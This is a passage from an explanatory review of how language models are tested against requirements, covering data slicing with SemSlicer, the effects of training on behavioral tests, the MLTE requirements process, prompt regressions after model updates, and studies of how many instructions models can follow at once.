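For example, a slice with 60% precision and 90% recall scores 72%. The table shows four of the setups, with the estimated cost of producing one slice from 6,000 online comments.

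| Setup | Average F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Template question, no examples | 63.0% | $0.26 |
| Template question, eight examples | 71.6% | $1.69 |
| Human-edited question, no examples | 71.9% | $8.13 |
| Human-edited question, eight examples | 75.9% | $9.56 |

SemSlicer took about 7 minutes on two graphics processors without examples and 15 with them. Crowd workers would cost an estimated $432 for the same job. These figures are from 2024, and newer models should do better.

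Accuracy varied widely, however. With the template and eight examples, F1 was 97.0% for book reviews on Amazon but only 29.8% for online comments that mention men. Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the human labels. The researchers reviewed 40 comments that SemSlicer had put into four slices where its precision, measured against those labels, was low. They decided that 24 of the comments did belong there, including one that referred to gay people only through the word "Pride".

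Imperfect slices can still reveal weaknesses. For each dataset, the researchers tested whether a model built for the task was significantly less accurate on each slice than it was overall. They found this for seven of the 26 correct slices. With SemSlicer's versions, they found the same seven and one false alarm.

Finding a weak slice is easier than measuring how weak it is, though. A toxicity model failed on 17.2% of comments labeled as mentioning gay people. SemSlicer's version of that slice had an F1 of only 40.9%, and the model failed on 12.2% of it. Comments that didn't belong in the slice probably pulled its failure rate toward the average. Someone deciding whether a failure rate is acceptable for a product therefore needs a more accurate slice than someone looking for problems.

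It is also unclear how well SemSlicer works for capabilities such as negation. All 26 slices concern what a text is about, such as a group of people, a feature of a hotel or a type of product. Asking whether a review is "related to negation" could return much the same reviews as the keyword "not" did in 2022. A tester would need to ask whether a negation reverses the verdict, which is harder for a model to answer.

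A researcher who tried SemSlicer ran into a similar problem. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, but the slice for "gender" was full of texts that merely contained gendered pronouns. New slices based on power imbalance took seven minutes to make, and the researcher agreed with most of their contents. Because slices are quick and cheap to make, people can see what their request produces and revise it, which may be as valuable as the labeling itself.

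### Training on the tests

As tests become easier to build, it becomes more tempting to use them as training data. A model may then learn the tests without learning the behavior, which makes a low failure rate weak evidence that it has learned the behavior. In the experiments mentioned earlier, Luz de Araujo and Roth used BERT models and the CheckList tests for sentiment, Quora question pairs and reading comprehension. Their score is the harmonic mean of the pass rate on the tests and the performance on ordinary data, so a model must do well on both to score high. The table gives the results for models trained first on ordinary data and then on a mixture of ordinary data and tests.

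| What the model trained on | Sentiment | Question pairs | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 72.9 | 74.7 | 67.6 |
| Other tests of the same behavior | 93.9 | 94.3 | 89.8 |
| Tests of other behaviors only | 90.0 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Tests of other capabilities only | 80.4 | 75.9 | 63.5 |

A developer who tested only the trained behaviors would see gains of about 20 points on all three tasks. On capabilities not covered in training, the gain was 7 points for sentiment and 1 for question pairs, and performance on the reading task fell.

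Without ordinary data in the second stage, the share of ordinary reading questions that a model answered exactly right fell from 84.6% to 3.8%. Some of these models answered ordinary questions with the first word of the passage, or with nothing, yet scored almost perfectly on the tests with known answers.

Models can also learn the template instead of the rule. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes the meaning. A model trained on only one of these patterns tends to give the same answer for the other. Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on behavioral tests with the methods available in 2023.

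Ribeiro and Lundberg were more optimistic, provided that testing continues after each repair. They trained RoBERTa models on equal amounts of ordinary data and tests of behaviors the models got wrong. When the tests came from CheckList templates, training often fixed one behavior but broke others, even with the ordinary data mixed in. With AdaTest, they looked for new failures after each round of training, added those to the data and trained again. One sentiment model learned that neutral statements about immigration are not negative, but then also rated "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral until another round of testing and training corrected it.

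On an especially difficult set of question pairs from outside the training data, accuracy fell from 44.4% to 32.9% after training with the templates but rose to 53.8% with AdaTest. For sentiment, accuracy on outside data rose from 62.0% to 63.0% with the templates and to 67.0% with AdaTest. The repeated search for failures seems to matter more than the exact mixture of data. When tests are used for training, evaluation requires new ones, ideally including some for capabilities that the training left out.

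### Negotiating and recording requirements

Weaver and SemSlicer help individual testers, but a team also has to agree on what its model must do. In *MLTEing Models* (2023), Maffey, Dotterrer and colleagues, including Lewis and Kästner, designed a process and software library for this called MLTE (Machine Learning Test and Evaluation, pronounced "melt"). The developers and the people who will use the model first agree on an accuracy goal. Once the model reaches it, they negotiate the other requirements, such as robustness, fairness and running costs. They record these as a list of properties in the software, and the developers attach a measurement and an acceptable range to each one, for example accuracy above 0.85. MLTE stores the results and compiles a report that everyone can read. The paper describes an early prototype and doesn't evaluate it.

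The follow-up *Using Quality Attribute Scenarios for ML Model Test Case Generation* (Brower-Sinning, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to make vague requests testable. A scenario states what happens to the model, under what conditions, and how to measure an acceptable response. The paper's example is an app that identifies flowers in a botanical garden. The request that it handle blurry photos becomes a test on three sets of artificially blurred images. The model passes if a statistical test finds no significant drop in its success rate. This is clearer than the original request, but with few images, the model could pass despite a large drop. Setting a maximum acceptable drop and using enough images to measure it would be safer.

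Several teams in an organization that builds mainly computer-vision and prediction models adopted MLTE after many of their models had failed during integration or in use. Brower-Sinning and colleagues write that users said MLTE made developers look beyond accuracy and caught problems earlier, but the paper gives no failure counts from before and after adoption.

*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) has since added a checklist of 30 qualities to MLTE, including privacy, response time and ease of retraining. These qualities are much broader than capabilities. Recognizing pedestrians in wheelchairs, for instance, would come under fairness or functional correctness, and a team using the checklist would still have to think of it. In a 2025 survey for the paper, 22 practitioners listed the properties they test or think they should test. Accuracy and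 related measures made up about 19% of the 128 answers, far more than any other property, and most of the others came up only once or twice.

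## Requirements for prompted language models, 2024 to 2026

The sentiment models and pedestrian detectors in the earlier examples each learned one task from data collected for that task. Many developers now skip collecting data and training a model. Instead, they send a general language model a prompt containing instructions and the text to work on, and use the reply in their product.

Developers who prompt a language model, unlike those who train one, may have no labeled data for testing, and tasks like travel advice rarely have a single right answer to use as a label. They do have a written statement of what they want, which Kästner found missing for trained models, but it covers only part of the behavior they expect. The model usually runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can change it while the prompt stays the same.

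### Updates that break a working prompt

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how such changes affect a filter for toxic text. They wrote four prompts, ranging from a one-line instruction to a version with two worked examples, and ran them on five OpenAI models released between March 2022 and September 2023. The texts were 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions among programmers on GitHub. They treated every pair of models as a possible update, which gave 80 comparisons. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of them, and most of the drops were larger than five points.

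The same update could raise accuracy with one prompt and lower it with another. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the online comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% with the worked examples. Developers who requested the model by its general name received the new version without notice.

Only 41 of the 1,000 online comments were toxic, so a filter that let everything through would be 95.9% accurate, more than any combination of prompt and model in the study. Ma and colleagues saw similar results with F1, however. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the better-balanced GitHub set, but 90% of the predictions that an update changed from right to wrong were failures to flag them.

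Ma and colleagues recommend running regression tests on slices of the data, to check that what worked before still works. Single predictions change too often to serve as tests (10.9% went from right to wrong), and a rise in overall accuracy can hide a loss on one slice. A slice fails its test when its accuracy drops by more than a set amount, much as the 2022 proposal judges a capability by its failure rate. They also advise developers to keep old prompts, since an earlier one may suit the new model better, and to allow for models that answer the same question differently on different runs.

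The problem persists. Providers retire a model version within 12 to 18 months of its general release, according to *AI Assurance* (2026). *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) reports an experiment on newer commercial models with 50 runs per test item. All nine combinations of an update and a benchmark showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. The latest update lowered the score on an instruction-following benchmark by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 under looser scoring, so whether a team sees a regression can depend on how exact its requirements are.

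### Sixty requirements and their validators

A prompt for a travel adviser might ask for a friendly tone and forbid bookings but not mention visas. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call this underspecification, meaning that the prompt omits something essential, so quite different answers can all comply with it. The paper, whose six authors include Kästner and Wu, appeared in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a series for language-processing research. It uses "requirement" for much of what the 2022 proposal called a capability.

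The researchers chose explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions as tasks. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose requirements by extracting them from published prompts, brainstorming likely failures, and criticizing smaller models' answers to find what was missing. They then removed near duplicates and overly specific items, and three people per task marked the requirements they thought important. Each task ended up with 20 requirements that at least one person had marked.

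Of the 60 requirements, 24 are conditional, meaning they apply only to some inputs. For example, a travel adviser should mention entry rules only if the trip calls for them. Developers seem to overlook such cases, since only three of the 21 requirements from published prompts are conditional.

Each requirement has a validator, an automatic check on whether an answer meets it. A short program can check a simple requirement such as a minimum length. For most others, one language model wrote a step-by-step evaluation plan and another, GPT-4.1-mini, applied it to each answer. A person reviewed 1,095 verdicts, with passes and failures balanced where possible, and agreed with 95.6% of them. Agreement varied between requirements, so the study's averages are more reliable than its result for any single requirement.

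To compare stated with unstated requirements, the researchers arranged each task's 20 requirements in a circle and wrote 20 prompts, each listing ten consecutive requirements. Every requirement therefore appeared in exactly half of the prompts. They ran each prompt on 100 test inputs.

### What models do without being told

Across GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of answers that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of answers. The table shows how often they did so for each kind of requirement.

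| Kind of requirement | Met at least 98% of the time when unstated |
|---|---|
| Applies to every input | 53.2% |
| Conditional | 22.9% |
| Format | 70.7% |
| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| From published prompts | 65.2% |
| From brainstorming | 40.0% |
| From errors of smaller models | 21.5% |

Developers apparently use much of their prompts to ask for things that the model would do anyway. The figure in the last row is low partly because those requirements came from mistakes that models had already made. Those requirements make up 25 of the 60, so the average of 41.1% depends a good deal on how the researchers compiled their list. The average was 25.1% on two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning.

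The result for conditional requirements probably overstates how well the models do, because the validators pass any answer to which the requirement doesn't apply. If one trip in five crosses a border, a travel adviser that never mentions visas still scores 80% on the visa requirement.

Unstated requirements were also less stable. Changing which other requirements appeared in the prompt moved the results more than twice as much for unstated requirements as for stated ones. To study updates, Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. In an update, 5.9% of requirements lost more than 20 points when they were unstated, almost twice the share when they were stated. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, for instance, product descriptions became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Results for requirements that a model rarely met could not fall much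 further, so the risk is presumably higher than 5.9% for the default behaviors a product relies on.

### The cost of stating everything

Putting every requirement in the prompt is only a partial remedy, because models can be less reliable at meeting each requirement when there are many. When the prompt stated one requirement, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B met it 98.7% of the time on average across the two models. With 19 stated, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama.

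Some requirements conflict. In about 11% of pairs, stating one requirement lowered the success rate of the other by more than five points. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners can follow conflicted with asking for a description of the error handling. Success rates also dropped sharply without an obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the model's limited ability to follow many instructions.

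That may be only part of the reason. The list for code explanations also limits the answer to 500 words. Covering dependencies, side effects, error handling, edge cases and possible applications leaves little room for an analogy, so a human writer would have to leave something out too.

### Choosing what to state

Yang and colleagues instead search for a good subset of requirements to state. For *n* requirements, a prompt corresponds to a list of zeros and ones,

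*r = (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) ∈ {0,1}ⁿ*

where *rᵢ* is 1 if the prompt states requirement *i* and 0 if it doesn't. The search looks for

*r\* = arg max f(r)*

which is the combination with the highest value of *f*. Here *f(r)* is the average success rate over all the requirements, including those left out of the prompt. Dropping a requirement that the model meets by default costs nothing and may help it with the others.

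Twenty requirements can be combined in about a million ways, and the researchers ran only nine trials. They used the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, a standard search method that divides the combinations tried so far into better and worse ones, estimates how common each choice is in each group, and then tries a combination that looks typical of the better group. With nine trials, they could find an improvement but were unlikely to find the best combination.

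The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last row comes from COPRO-R, a version of an existing tool that rewrites the whole prompt and uses the validators to compare its attempts.

| Prompt | Code explanation | Travel advice | Product descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 requirements stated | 75.4% | 80.3% | 83.5% |
| Subset found by the search | 77.3% | 81.0% | 92.2% |
| Rewritten by COPRO-R | 84.2% | 81.1% | 91.3% |

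The search gained 3.8 points on average, mostly on product descriptions. Yang and colleagues report that it also cut the number of tokens in the prompts (the word fragments that models process and providers charge for) by 41 to 45%, though their token counts work out to a reduction of 43 to 51%.

COPRO-R gained 5.8 points on average. The original tool, which relies on a general quality score, gained less and made travel advice slightly worse. However, the validators make each trial use more resources. When the researchers gave both tools the same budget on code explanation, the original came within 0.2 points of COPRO-R but took 2.8 times as long.

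Other work also suggests that leaving things out of a prompt can help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) describes 54 cases in which removing a detail from a programming problem turned a wrong solution by Claude Sonnet 4 into a right one. In nine of these cases, a stated limit, such as the range of input values, had led the model to write an optimized program with a bug in it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that files of standing instructions for coding agents raised costs without significantly improving success, and recommends including only specific instructions that the code doesn't supply.

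### Testing more than the prompt states

A team that shortens its prompt this way needs to test for more behaviors than the prompt lists. For example, the travel adviser may mention visas by default, so the team can drop that instruction. If an update changes the default, only a test for visas will reveal it. The team can then restore the instruction or rerun the search on the new model with the same full list of behaviors.

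The average in *f* counts every requirement equally, so a missing visa warning lowers the score no more than a dull opening does. A team would do better to weight the requirements or set a minimum success rate for the critical ones.

Yang and colleagues also estimate how many answers a developer must read to have a probability *p* of discovering a missing requirement by chance:

*N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − a · b · c)*

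Here *a* is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, *b* is how often the model violates it on those inputs, and *c* is the chance that the developer notices a violation. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it on half of those, a developer who notices every violation needs to read 29 answers to have a 95% chance of discovering the requirement. A developer who overlooks half of the violations needs to read 59. Few people will read that many answers after every change, which is a reason to use tools like Weaver that suggest requirements in advance.

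Running the same prompt several times and looking for disagreement does not reliably reveal that a task description is incomplete. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) found that coding models gave more varied answers on average when a description lacked details, but on many of these tasks they settled on the same interpretation every time.

It is uncertain how well all this would work in practice, because Yang and colleagues didn't study developers at work and their 240 main prompts are artificial. Each is a one-line task followed by a list of requirements. They tried one real prompt, a set of 25 rules for building websites. The search cut it from 431 tokens to 121 and raised the average success rate from 44.1% to 47.4%.

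### Newer models under many instructions

Newer models have replaced the ones in that study and can follow more instructions, but they still have limits. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for short essays that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed every rule in 93.8% of essays with 10 rules, 75.0% with 20 and 23.8% with 40. With 80 rules, no model obeyed them all in more than 2% of essays.

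Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, found a much lower limit. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, met all its constraints less than half the time once there were seven. The limit is probably lower because Vasileva's rules are harder. Most of Eliav's only require or forbid a word, while Vasileva's include avoiding a letter throughout or making each sentence longer than the last. The number of instructions a model can follow is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how difficult they are.

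Vasileva also found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly the product of the individual chances. If the same held for GPT-4o, which met an average of 85.0% of requirements when given 19, fewer than 5% of its answers would meet all 19.

How much of the answer an instruction covers also matters. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) had models write documents under up to 80 constraints, including some on content. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section, but 0.71 when all of them applied to the whole document, even with far fewer constraints. No model scored above 0.85 on either set of whole-document tasks. Most of the requirements in the 2025 study concern the whole answer, so developers using newer models may still benefit from choosing which ones to state.

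Rewriting a crowded prompt seems to help weaker models most. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 reorganize lists of 8 to 20 instructions, merging overlaps and noting which instruction should take priority in a conflict. The share of instructions followed then rose by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no reliable change for Sonnet. Rewriting could not make some combinations workable, such as requiring both section headings and an answer in JSON, a strict data format.

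Unlike *LIFT*, these three studies of instruction limits and rewriting used programs to check every rule. Requirements such as cultural sensitivity need a model as judge, and model judges can score answers too high. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues that gave ten instructions at once. A model judged that 65.7% of answers met all ten, but a program found that only 21.3% did. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same answers with three judges. Changing the judge moved a model's score by five to nine points but hardly affected the ranking of the models.

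An imperfect judge, like an imperfect slice, is better for comparing options, such as two prompts, than for deciding whether a failure rate is low enough for release. The judge is often a hosted model too, so developers need to keep its version fixed. Otherwise, an update to the judge may look like a change in their product.
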